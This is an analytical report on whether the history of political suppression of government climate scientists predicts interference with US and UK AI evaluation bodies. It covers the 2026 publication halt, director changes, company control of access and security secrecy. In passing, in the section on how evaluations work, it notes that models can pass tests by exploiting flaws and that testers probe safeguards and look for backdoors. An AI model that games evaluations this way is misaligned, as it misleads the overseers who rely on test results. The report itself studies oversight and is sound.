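# Where the climate-science suppression precedent fails to fit government AI safety experts

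## The climate precedent and the government AI institutes

The climate precedent is the record of political interference with government climate scientists, used as a guide to what may happen to other government experts. Most of the record comes from the United States and Canada since the early 2000s. The experts at issue here test artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities at two public bodies, one in the US Department of Commerce and the other in the British government. Both bodies originally had "AI Safety Institute" in their names, but both have since changed them, the American body twice, so this report calls them the US center and the UK institute.

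People who worry about political interference with government AI safety experts can point to climate science as a precedent. If officials softened their own scientists' inconvenient findings on warming, they might do the same to a finding that a popular AI model can help someone build a weapon. This argument depends on how similar the two situations are.

### Four climate cases

In December 2005 the press office at NASA headquarters refused to make James Hansen, who directed one of the agency's climate laboratories, available for a radio interview. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Investigative Summary Regarding Allegations that NASA Suppressed Climate Change Science* (2008), the refusal was part of a wider practice in which the office "reduced, marginalized, or mischaracterized" climate science in its news releases and media contacts from the fall of 2004 to early 2006.

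In 2002 and 2003, the White House Council on Environmental Quality edited at least three government climate reports. In one research plan, its staff, mainly chief of staff Philip Cooney, made at least 294 changes that stressed uncertainty or played down the human role in warming, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Oversight Committee Releases Report* (2007).

The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Canada Quashing Climate Science* (2010) reports that Stephen Harper's Conservative government required federal scientists to get permission before speaking to reporters, and that political appointees had to approve any statement on climate science. Canada's information commissioner later examined how five federal science bodies had applied their media rules from 2002 to 2014, and found that they had not done so in a way that met the public's need for information (Office of the Information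 Commissioner of Canada, *2017-2018 Annexes*).

In April 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the volunteers writing the sixth National Climate Assessment, a report on climate change in the United States that Congress requires. About 400 had already started work, New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported, and the White House did not answer questions about the reason for the dismissals.

The four cases differ. NASA's inspector general found no credible evidence that senior NASA or administration officials had ordered the press office to play down climate, and attributed the problem largely to a few senior employees in that office. Cooney, by contrast, worked in the White House. In Canada the problem was how departments applied their rules, and in 2025 the authors lost their roles before they had a report that anyone could edit. In their defense, NASA's press officials said many of the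 draft releases were poorly written or too technical. Cooney also defended his edits, telling Congress that they were recommendations made in a normal interagency review to bring reports into line with administration policy, according to Government Executive's *Ex-Bush aide defends changes to global warming reports* (2007).

### How outsiders could recognize interference

Since officials denied wrongdoing, other people had to establish it from evidence. Five features of government climate science helped them, and the most useful was a draft to compare with the edited text. Congressional investigators obtained successive versions of the research plan, and *Full Committee Hearing on Political Interference with Science* (2007), a House Oversight Committee memo, sets the sentences side by side. Cooney changed a statement that warming "will" affect Arctic land areas to say that it "may," and the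 White House version replaced "severe" impacts with "significant (positive or negative)" ones. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the memo, and "systematic" is one party's description of the effort, but readers can judge the paired sentences without trusting the staff.

The drafts partly support Cooney's defense and partly undercut it. Leaders of the government's climate research program accepted about 80 percent of some 110 White House revisions to another report, which looks like ordinary review. But they objected in writing to others, including one that added "in the long run" to a sentence on when climate models would yield useful information, and that phrase still went into the final text. Cooney had also written "These changes must be made" on a cover sheet for edits to an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) report, which is hard to reconcile with merely recommending them.

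NASA's scientists kept publishing in journals and speaking at conferences throughout the dispute, and in an audit of four NASA centers, none of the 287 authors surveyed knew of any research that management had suppressed. This narrows the charge against NASA to press releases and interviews. Open data and publication also made the charge easier to prove, because anyone could compare the published science with what the press office was willing to announce.

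NASA was also a civilian agency, which Congress had set up for peaceful research. Its press officials defended themselves to the inspector general by citing the volume and quality of the drafts, while Cooney cited consistency with policy. Neither defense rested on secrecy, so an investigator who rejected the stated reasons did not have to wonder whether a classified file contained a better one.

Investigators could measure conduct against standing legal duties to report. The National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958 requires NASA to provide for the "widest practicable and appropriate dissemination" of its results. The inspector general relied on those words and could not envision a case in which the law would let press officials tone down publicly funded research because it clashed with administration priorities. The duty for the National Climate Assessment is more specific. Climate.us'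 *A response from former USGCRP leaders* (2026) quotes the Global Change Research Act of 1990, which requires a report to the president and Congress at least every four years. Such a duty makes lapses visible but does not prevent them. The U.S. Global Change Research Program has published five assessments since 1990, while a strict four-year schedule would have produced eight by 2022.

Last, climate science has a large research community outside government, whose members notice changes and can complain more freely. EPA staff warned their administrator that accepting the White House edits would bring "severe criticism from the science and environmental community," and the administrator then cut the climate section altogether. Outsiders also gathered evidence. In a survey by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, 150 federal climate scientists said they had personally experienced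 political interference within five years, and the group received reports of at least 435 incidents, according to the House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Committee Holds Hearing on Political Influence on Government Climate Change Scientists*. These figures show that the problem extended beyond one press office, but they are weaker evidence of how common it was, since scientists with a grievance had more reason to reply.

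Not every case had all five features. The 2025 dismissals left no edited draft and were conspicuous mainly because of the statute and the outside authors. The features also don't always settle the motive. In August 2026 the administration proposed to change how the fifth assessment, published in 2023, treats its worst-case scenarios. It cited UN scientists' finding that one such scenario was implausible, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report* (2026). In *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment* (2026), the Rutgers University climate scientist Bob Kopp agreed that very high emissions scenarios are not the expected course of events. He still wanted the whole amendment withdrawn, arguing that it lacked a sound scientific basis and that such a revision belongs in the next assessment,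 with its authors and peer review. The text, the law and the criticism are all public, but people can still dispute whether the government is correcting the science or distorting it.

### What the AI institutes do

US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the American institute on November 1, 2023, at an AI safety summit in Britain. Rappler reported that it would evaluate the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, and that Raimondo promised a formal partnership with the British institute, which already had its name. The department placed the new institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that works on measurement and technical standards. Its immediate purpose was to carry out duties that President Biden's executive order on AI had given the department, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary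 Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The last two words come from a September 2026 order in which President Trump told agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," as Giella (2026) describes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. According to its official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center will lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models for hidden backdoors.

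The UK institute has a similar scope. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* describes the institute's purpose as building a body of scientific evidence for policymakers on the most serious risks from AI, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Testers need the developer's permission to work with most leading models before their public release. The US center gets this pre-release access through voluntary agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI signed up in the spring of 2026, joining Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agreements date from 2024 and have been renegotiated. Testers don't need permission for an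 open-weight model, because anyone can download its files. The center has assessed one such model, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

Once they have access, the testers choose tasks whose results they can grade. They might ask the model to break into a practice computer network, or to solve a laboratory problem that would hold up someone making a pathogen. They run each task repeatedly, count the successes, and compare the score with those of earlier models or human specialists. In red-teaming, the testers try to get past the safeguards that should make the model refuse harmful requests. Testers have to interpret scores carefully because a model can sometimes pass a test by exploiting a flaw in it. The US center has written about this problem on its research blog.

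Some of this work requires knowledge that a standards agency lacks. In November 2024 the center set up a taskforce with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The center has thus been a civilian office with military and intelligence partners from early on, while NASA's climate laboratories had no comparable partners.

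Neither body regulates AI. Nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to heed the US center, and the UK institute has no direct regulatory powers either, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. Their findings matter only if they reach someone who will act on them, such as a company engineer who fixes a weakness, a minister, or a member of the public who reads a report. In June 2026, though, the White House told the US center to stop publishing its assessments.

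### Suppression, withholding and change of remit

Suppression means stopping or altering an expert's finding because it is politically unwelcome, rather than because it is wrong or dangerous to publish. Withholding means leaving a finding unpublished for any reason. A change of remit means the government changes what its experts are assigned to study, so some findings are never made.

Whether an act counts as suppression depends largely on the reason for it, and other definitions treat the reason differently. The NASA inspector general found no settled legal meaning of "scientific suppression" and collected several definitions from scholars. A society of environmental epidemiologists defines it as obstructing the study or release of findings for any reason other than concern for their "validity or objectivity." Under that definition, an official who withholds a correct recipe for a nerve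 agent is suppressing science. The law professor Robert Kuehn's definition is closer to the sense used here, because it concerns pressure on scientists over "unwelcome" data or theories.

Trackers of political interference also define it broadly. The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund's *Science Still Under Attack* (2026) introduces a new version of the Silencing Science Tracker, a database of government efforts to restrict research, education, and the publication or use of scientific information. That description does not require any particular motive. This is reasonable for a complete log, but it means an entry does not establish suppression in the narrower sense.

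A change of remit is the hardest of these to judge from outside. Elected governments are entitled to set priorities, and the NASA inspector general noted that political decisions occur every day in government, "and properly so." Yet Kuehn's definition also covers attempts to prevent the creation of unwelcome data, and an official who wants to avoid a finding may prefer to stop anyone from looking for it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Authors for Forthcoming Sixth National Climate Assessment Disbanded by Trump Administration* (2025) prints in full the email that dismissed the climate assessment's authors. The email was worded as a change of remit, stating that the scope of the report was "currently being reevaluated," which could equally describe an honest review or an attempt to suppress the report.

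### Four inferences from the precedent

The comparison between AI evaluators and climate scientists is constructed; no named writer seems to have argued for or against it in print. The nearest thing is an entry in an anonymous tracker, The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), which calls the June 2026 instruction a kind of suppression. It lists the instruction with cases such as a blocked vaccine study and a government database that flags park signs on climate and slavery, but doesn't argue from one case to another. Other writers who bring climate science into debates about AI usually have in mind the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. *The Science of AI Is Too Important*, for example, concerns whether scientific independence leads to political irrelevance, which is a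 question about how to organize expert advice rather than about government interference with it.

Someone who does take the climate record as a guide could draw four conclusions from it. These are best judged separately, because one may hold for AI evaluators even if another does not.

One claim drawn from the precedent is that governments will interfere with their AI experts too. The climate cases involve three governments in two countries, using quite different methods, which suggests that the temptation is general. But people remember these cases because interference took place. The first Trump administration, which was unsympathetic to climate policy, still released the fourth National Climate Assessment. Interference seems to happen often enough to plan for. It also needs a motive, which was easy to see in the climate cases because the findings strengthened the case for policies that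 the government of the day did not want.

Another is a diagnosis: when a finding goes unpublished, that is a sign of interference. Here a little probability helps. Start with the odds that officials are interfering, before any finding has gone missing. Once one does, the odds become

new odds = old odds × P(withheld, if there is interference) / P(withheld, if there is none).

For NASA's press releases, the bottom of that fraction was small because the law favored publication and secrecy was no excuse for withholding. A missing release was therefore evidence against the press office. If government AI experts often hold findings back for good reasons, the fraction falls toward one and an outsider can infer almost nothing from their silence. The diagnosis therefore applies to AI only to the extent that honest reasons for withholding are rare there.

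The record also suggests protecting experts with scientific integrity rules, which guarantee in writing that they may publish and speak without political clearance. Such rules seem to help where somebody with authority wants them to work. When NASA's leaders learned how bad the conflict had become, they brought in new policies, and a career civil servant took over a senior press post that a political appointee had held. In Canada, the information commissioner found nothing wrong with the media policies as written, but the departments did not follow them, and investigators found fear among the public servants they spoke to.

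Finally, the climate precedent suggests that speaking out can be a winning strategy for experts. NASA's senior managers acted after congressional staff and reporters alerted them. Rick Piltz, who left the government's climate research program over the White House edits, gave Congress a first-hand account of them. The climate assessment authors dismissed in 2025 have had more mixed results. *After Trump Scraps Key Climate Report, Scientists Plow Ahead Anyway* (Society of Environmental Journalists, 2026) reports that some carried on outside government and have published a first paper. This continues the research but does not give Congress the report that the law requires. They could do this much only because they could still get the material for a climate assessment after losing their government roles.

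## The case that the precedent applies

The best evidence that governments treat AI experts as they once treated climate scientists comes from the US center in 2026. According to unnamed sources, the White House forced out the center's new director in April after four days, and in June White House officials told the center to stop issuing public reports on AI models. The next director resigned in July, and in November two former officials said that the administration had asked staff to report informally to a White House office. All this happened in under seven months, and nearly every step has a parallel in the climate record. The reasons are harder to establish because most of the explanations come from anonymous sources.

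### A director for four days

Collin Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, two of the companies whose models the center tests. He started work as its director on Monday, April 20, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), a summary of a Washington Post story. The Post's anonymous sources gave two explanations: officials were worried about his past work at Anthropic, and some senior people at the White House had not heard about the appointment in advance.

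The administration was at odds with Anthropic at the time. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology and that Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had declared it a "supply chain risk to national security." Mitchell also reports the Commerce Department's blander account, which mentions neither Anthropic nor the White House. An official there thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction while he was still going through the hiring formalities.

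In both versions, Burns lost the job within days and Chris Fall got it. The versions differ on who made the decision, and only the Commerce version comes from an official speaking for the department. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thought it obvious that the Anthropic connection was to blame, and called the decision "a dumb but predictable own goal." His remark carries some weight because he had no evident reason to make the administration look bad, but he made it on social media and didn't claim to have witnessed the decision.

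The closest climate case is from 2025, when the government dismissed the National Climate Assessment's authors before they had written anything it could object to. Burns likewise can't have produced an unwelcome finding in four days. If the Post's sources are right, he lost the job over his former employer. His removal could still affect later findings, because the director of a testing office has a say in which models it tests and how bluntly it describes the results, and any successor would know what had happened to Burns.

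A more innocent reading is also possible, because it is reasonable to hesitate before putting a recent Anthropic employee in charge of testing Anthropic's models. But Burns had dealt with part of that problem by giving up valuable stock in the company, according to Ball, and nobody in the administration seems to have cited a conflict of interest. Burns's successor, Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during the first Trump administration and had a long career in government and academia, so the choice doesn't look like an attempt to install a loyalist with no scientific background.

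### The publication halt

The Wall Street Journal reported the publication halt on June 9, citing unnamed sources, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the details. Several administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews. The pause was to last while the administration carried out Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed a week earlier and which moves some testing into a classified process. The center would keep evaluating models and sharing results inside the government.

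The order came "amid growing concern" that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, in Gizmodo's paraphrase of the Journal. One of those models was Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had at first given only to a limited group of organizations so they could look for security holes. "Amid" means the halt came at a time of concern but doesn't quite make that concern the reason, and no official seems to have stated the reason publicly. When the Journal asked, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied anything, replying that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort."

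The same story contains another possible reason. Some officials believed that the executive order gave a new group work the center was already doing, and the Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. So Cairncross helped silence an office whose role was shrinking as his own side's grew. This may have been a coincidence, but people who win a dispute over who does the work often want the losing office to stop speaking for the government.

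The halt was unusually broad compared with the climate cases. NASA's press officers dealt with news releases one at a time, and Philip Cooney edited particular documents. The halt covered reports the center had not yet written, and it came from outside the department that employs the experts. As it did when it dismissed the climate assessment's authors, the government presented the halt as a pause for reorganization and gave no end date.

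The halt was incomplete in practice. The center released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) on July 17, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report with the UK institute, followed six days later. Both are about Chinese models. Someone arguing for the precedent could call this selective, since the public could read about the weak safeguards of foreign competitors while the center's work on American models stayed inside the government. An administration that wanted to hide inconvenient findings about its own country's industry would behave in much this way, but so would one that saw less need to protect the details of a model that anybody could download.

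### Complaints from both parties

In the climate disputes of the 2000s, much of the congressional evidence came from Democratic staff, so the administration's defenders could treat it as one party's case. That is harder to do with the halt, because Republican Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina wrote on June 26 to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, asking them to let the center's research be published "to the extent possible." He sent copies to four cabinet-level officials and agency heads and to the White House chief of staff.

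Budd (2026) bases his case on competition. He argues that open findings help later researchers and that the leading American companies have come to trust the center's experts. The center's public comparisons showed how far Chinese models lagged behind American ones, and its work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe products. Budd supports the administration's security aims and praises the National Security Agency (NSA), one of the agencies the executive order put in charge of classified testing. He wants the NSA and the center to work together.

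The letter is good evidence that a Republican ally of the administration saw a downside to the halt. It is weaker evidence of suppression, because Budd never suggests that anyone stopped a report to hide its contents. He also concedes, with the words "to the extent possible," that some findings should stay private. He relied on the Journal's story, which he cites in a footnote, so the letter doesn't independently confirm that the order existed.

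Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, was more suspicious. In an August 13 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Khanna (2026) asked for the "specific justifications" for the loss of two directors, the removal of a web page about testing agreements with companies, and the halt. He wanted answers by September 1. He wrote that the White House had reportedly "ousted" both Fall and Burns, although earlier in the letter he said Fall had resigned.

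Khanna also complained that the center no longer published results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. NIST's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from the company that makes Kimi K3, had found that the model agreed with about 26 percent of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7 percent in English. The summaries of the two July assessments include no such scores, even though the administration had told the center in its AI Action Plan to study the subject and publish "as appropriate."

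This gap fits poorly with the theory that officials block whatever embarrasses them, because evidence that Chinese models repeat Chinese propaganda would have suited an administration that often talks about beating China. The administration may have had a diplomatic reason to go easy on Beijing, but Khanna offers no evidence of one. The scores could also be missing because a small staff put hacking tests first.

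### Fall's resignation and the White House

The Commerce Department confirmed on July 20 that Fall was leaving, three months after taking over. Collins (2026), in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, notes that nobody gave a reason. A Commerce official told reporters that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But the department's statement in April had called Fall the center's "next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, and the part Mitchell quotes doesn't mention a short stay. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as the center's acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks."

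Fall's departure adds less to the case than any other event of 2026, because people leave government jobs for many reasons and Fall has not publicly complained of interference. The long vacancy matters more, because an acting director who also runs all of NIST has less time to defend one small office and less reason to challenge the White House over it.

By October the White House was planning to move three of the center's senior officials there, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes the plan, citing the news site The Information. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were being made.

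According to a senior Commerce official in that story, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center about six months earlier, which would have been around April, before the halt. If they accepted, Cairncross may have given the June order partly in a role that Lutnick, the responsible cabinet secretary, had asked him to take. The invitation doesn't make the order harmless, but it makes the order look less like an outsider gagging another department's scientists.

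On November 8 the Associated Press reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the AP article carried by ABC News, relies on two former government officials who wanted anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. The Information's sources were a White House official and a senior Commerce official, so the two stories probably have separate origins. They broadly support each other but describe slightly different things. The Information's account of a plan to move three people describes something more formal than a request that staff keep the White House informed, and it isn't clear whether one had turned into the other.

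Critics told the Associated Press that the arrangement might politicize decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that the White House could have findings altered or muted to please the technology industry. This part of the case most resembles Canada under Stephen Harper. An informal arrangement may be harder to resist than a written rule, because it leaves no document for a journalist to request or an inspector to compare with the law. But the critics were describing a fear, and the article gives no example of the White House changing a result.

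It also isn't clear that the industry wants the center silenced. OpenAI called for a stronger center a week before the halt and later urged policymakers to give it more money and support. Other companies may disagree, but anyone who argues that officials are silencing the testers as a favor to the companies has to explain why one of the biggest asked for the opposite.

### The argument for closeness

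Supporters of the new arrangement argue that it could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. More money would help, since ABC News puts the center's annual allocation at only $10 million.

The point about prominence matters for an office that nobody has to obey. In the summer of 2026, decision-makers mostly paid it little attention. When the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's newest models over their hacking abilities, the center had apparently tested one of them a few days earlier, but Transformer found that its evaluations seemed to have had little influence. The decision resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. An evaluator who works near those people might achieve more than one who publishes careful reports from a standards agency.

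Britain offers some support for this. Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer considers the institute the more influential of the two bodies. Evidently, an evaluator can be close to a head of government and still do good technical work.

Still, the center could have the president's full attention without being free to publish, so the public might learn nothing from it. A climate scientist in that position would have had reason to feel both important and silenced. Congress sets the center's budget, so White House favor would help its funding only if it swayed the people who write the spending bills.

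The Associated Press found in November that the center still had no permanent director, and no appointment seems to have followed by early December. Public reporting doesn't appear to have resumed either. In late November the only news item on the center's page at NIST was the July assessment of GLM-5.2.

### Does the halt meet the definition?

The halt counts as suppression only if experts had a finding they wanted to release and someone stopped them for a political reason.

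The center certainly had findings. It kept testing through the summer, and one of its conclusions became public. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that, after the government lifted the export restrictions, Anthropic announced that the center's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." So the public heard the government's technical opinion of a company's product from the company, which had every reason to repeat the flattering part. But nobody seems to have identified a particular report that was ready for release when the order arrived, whereas investigators of the climate documents could point to the sentence that Cooney had changed.

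One can only infer whether the experts wanted to publish. They had been publishing until shortly before the halt, and Budd cites an evaluation of a DeepSeek model that the center published on May 1. People who publish regularly usually want to continue. But no current employee has objected on the record, and the center has had no equivalent of Rick Piltz, the climate program's whistleblower. Some of the staff may have agreed that the newest results were too dangerous to publish.

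The evidence about who stopped publication is better, though still second-hand. The Journal's sources named Cairncross as one of several officials involved. Two members of Congress from different parties then wrote to the administration about the order, and the White House doesn't seem to have denied that it happened, despite having months to do so. No written version of the order is public.

The case is weakest on the reason for the halt. Three explanations fit the known facts. Officials may have feared that the reports would help attackers, or wanted a rival office out of the way while they set up their own testing process, or disliked what the reports showed or were about to show. Only the last is suppression in the sense used here, and it has the least direct evidence, since none of the Journal's sources, as Gizmodo relays them, complained about the content of a report. Under the environmental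 epidemiologists' broader definition, the halt would count as suppression whichever explanation is right.

Defenders of the precedent can reply that the pattern of events proves the motive, even if no single event does. Transformer presents the removal of Burns, the deleted web page and the halt as one sequence, and read that way they do look like a campaign. This is the most persuasive version of the argument, but it depends a good deal on the events being independent of one another.

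Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that an observer starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance (odds of 1 to 4) that officials want to control the center's findings. Suppose also that Burns's removal, the halt, Fall's exit and the new reporting line are each twice as likely if they do. If the four events are independent, the odds double four times to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. But the events may have a common cause. Gizmodo describes a fight inside the White House over who gets to review the most powerful models. In such a fight, officials could remove a director whom senior people hadn't approved, silence the office that lost, and pull its staff toward the winners, whatever the tests had found. If that fight explains all four events, together they are little more evidence of deliberate control than one of them alone. The odds then double only once, to 1 to 2, or about a one-in-three chance.

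The precedent works better as a forecast of interference in general. In 2023, someone who had studied the climate cases might have predicted that political officials would eventually intervene in who led the new institute, what it could publish and whom it answered to. According to the available reporting, all three had happened within three years. The forecast didn't depend on officials disliking any particular result, and a quarrel between offices can still leave experts without an outlet.

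## The case that the precedent does not apply

A critic could raise at least four objections to comparing AI testing bodies with climate laboratories. The AI bodies are small and new, companies decide which models the bodies see, some of their findings would help attackers, and the science of AI risk is unsettled. Officials, companies and commentators have made these points, though none of them seems to have had climate science in mind.

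### When a difference matters

The philosopher Mary Hesse held that an analogy fails when the two cases differ in some essential property, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). A long list of differences is therefore not enough by itself to invalidate a comparison. Physicists once developed the theory of heat by comparing heat to a flowing fluid. In Hesse's view, the comparison became unacceptable once they learned that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

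According to the encyclopedia, her rule is too strict because what counts as essential depends on what someone wants to infer. A box differs from a rectangle in many basic ways, but someone who knows that a square has the largest area of any rectangle with a given perimeter can reasonably guess that a cube has the largest volume of any box with a given surface area.

Another philosopher, Paul Bartha, therefore asks what connected the known facts to the conclusion in the familiar case, and whether the same connection could hold in the new one. A difference between the cases defeats the inference only if it breaks that connection. A review of Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning* describes his example of a buyer who finds two used cars alike in everything she cares about and so has no reason to prefer either. A difference in color would matter only if she cared about color.

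For the climate record, this means asking what made each of the four inferences reasonable in the first place.

| Inference | What supported it in the climate cases | What would defeat it for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction: officials will interfere with their AI experts | Officials had a motive to interfere and the power to do it | Officials lack the motive or the power |
| Diagnosis: a missing finding is a sign of interference | Honest reasons for withholding were rare | Findings often go missing for honest reasons |
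| Remedy: integrity rules protect experts | Experts had findings to publish, and someone with authority wanted the rules to work | Nobody can enforce the rules, or the obstacle lies outside the government |
| Advice: experts gain by speaking out | Congress, reporters and other scientists could check a complaint | Outsiders can't check it, or the expert loses too much by making it |

How much the differences between the two cases matter also depends on the strength of the conclusion. The prediction requires only that officials interfere at some point, so it can survive differences that would undermine the diagnosis, which is that they interfered with a particular finding.

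### Too small and too new

The US center is "tiny," in the words of the Associated Press article that ABC News carried, with about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. Senator Budd, who wants it to keep publishing, calls it "relatively new." Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role*, from the Washington think tank, describes the original institute as established "on a temporary basis." These descriptions suggest an argument:

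1. Officials interfered with climate scientists at long-established agencies such as NASA, where law and custom favored publication.
2. The US center and the UK institute are small, and both date from 2023.
3. Therefore the treatment of climate scientists is a poor guide to the treatment of AI evaluators.

The premises are true, but they don't refute the prediction, because a small office is easier to silence. According to *On the US AI Safety Institute* (Ball, 2025), the government's personnel office suggested on the first day of Trump's second term that agencies consider firing probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires with weaker job protection. Almost everyone at the institute was on probation. The firings Ball feared didn't happen, but they would have nearly emptied the institute, whereas an older agency would have kept most of its staff.

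Being small could also protect an office, but only while its findings have little influence. Officials may not bother to silence people whom nobody has to obey. Once a report threatens to embarrass someone powerful, though, they have a reason to, and the office is still easy to silence.

The objection is stronger against the remedy. NASA's senior managers had the authority to reform its press office. A small, temporary office has fewer people of that rank, and employees who are easy to fire will hesitate to insist on their rights. Congress could help make the office more secure, and MeriTalk reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was preparing a bill to make the center's work permanent.

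A missing report is slightly weaker evidence of suppression in a small team, because its author may simply have left. Staff who speak out also run a greater risk, since officials can more easily guess who talked to a reporter. How much this matters in practice depends on whether the larger, older departments around the two bodies make them harder to silence than other teams of their size.

### Companies decide what evaluators see

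In September 2026 Anthropic declined to give the UK institute its Mythos 5.1 model for testing before release, although it gave access to similar American organizations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays the story from the Financial Times. Later that month Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that OpenAI might do the same. American testing has the same weakness, as The Next Web points out: a company that found a dangerous ability in its own model could legally decline to submit it. A critic could reason as follows:

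1. Evaluators can report only on models that they are able to test.
2. For most leading models, the developer decides whether they can test before release.
3. Therefore developers control what evaluators report, and a history of officials silencing scientists concerns the wrong culprits.

The trouble is that a finding needs two permissions, and the argument mentions only one of them. Roughly,

P(public sees a finding) = P(company allows the test) × P(officials allow publication, once the test is done).

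Suppose companies allow 80 percent of the tests evaluators want, and officials let them publish half the results. The public then sees 40 percent of the possible findings. If companies allow only 40 percent of the tests, the public sees 20 percent. That is a serious loss, but officials are still blocking half the results. The prediction fails only if companies allow so little testing that officials have nothing to block.

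Explaining why a report is missing also requires finding out whether a test took place. The government sometimes discloses this. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that the UK institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so lack of access couldn't explain a missing report on that model.

An integrity rule solves only part of the problem, because it can stop a minister from blocking a report but can't make a company give evaluators access to a model. Speaking out is also riskier for evaluators than it was for climate scientists. The dismissed climate assessment authors could still get their material, while an evaluator who resigns loses access to unreleased models, and one who embarrasses a company may lead it to withhold its next model from colleagues.

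The premise about developers may be going out of date. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, treats the June export restrictions on Anthropic's models as a reminder that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded." A month later, two unnamed sources told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and organizations could use the newest models. A White House official replied that it doesn't approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). If officials are steering access, a company that refuses it may be carrying out a political decision, and officials would be responsible, as in the climate cases. The objection therefore depends on who decides to keep a model from the evaluators.

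### Secrecy as a duty

Nobody could build a weapon from a temperature record, but a report on how to get past a model's safeguards could help people who want to misuse it. The June executive order acts on this kind of worry by letting the director of the NSA decide when to share classified test results with developers and researchers, as Senator Budd describes it. Budd agrees that the government "can't ignore" the risk of adversaries stealing American technology. The argument for silence is short:

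1. Some findings would show attackers which models can help them, or how to defeat the safeguards.
2. Governments have a duty not to help attackers.
3. Therefore a government that withholds such findings is doing its duty, and its silence is no sign of suppression.

A missing finding is weaker evidence of interference when honest officials also withhold many findings for security reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials who want to interfere would withhold 90 percent of unwelcome findings. If honest officials withhold 10 percent, a missing finding makes the odds of interference nine times higher. If honest officials withhold 60 percent, the odds rise by only half. An observer who began with a 20 percent suspicion of interference would end at about 69 percent in the first case and 27 percent in the second.

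Still, the argument excuses silence only about findings that would help an attacker. RUSI accepts that frontier models deserve some security attention, but objects that the order defines the models it covers by a classified threshold, on "criteria that no one outside can see." CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalized in August. Hiding such rules may be justified, perhaps to stop companies from preparing for the test, but that requires a separate argument. The duty not to help attackers doesn't obviously cover a rulebook, a list of tested models, or a finding that the safeguards held, so the diagnosis still largely applies to them.

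Meanwhile the prediction gets stronger, because officials with a motive to interfere gain an excuse, national security, that outsiders can't check. Commerce Secretary Lutnick has complained that the government used "censorship and regulations" "under the guise of national security," according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. He was criticizing limits on companies, not the hiding of test results, but he evidently thinks officials can use security as a pretext.

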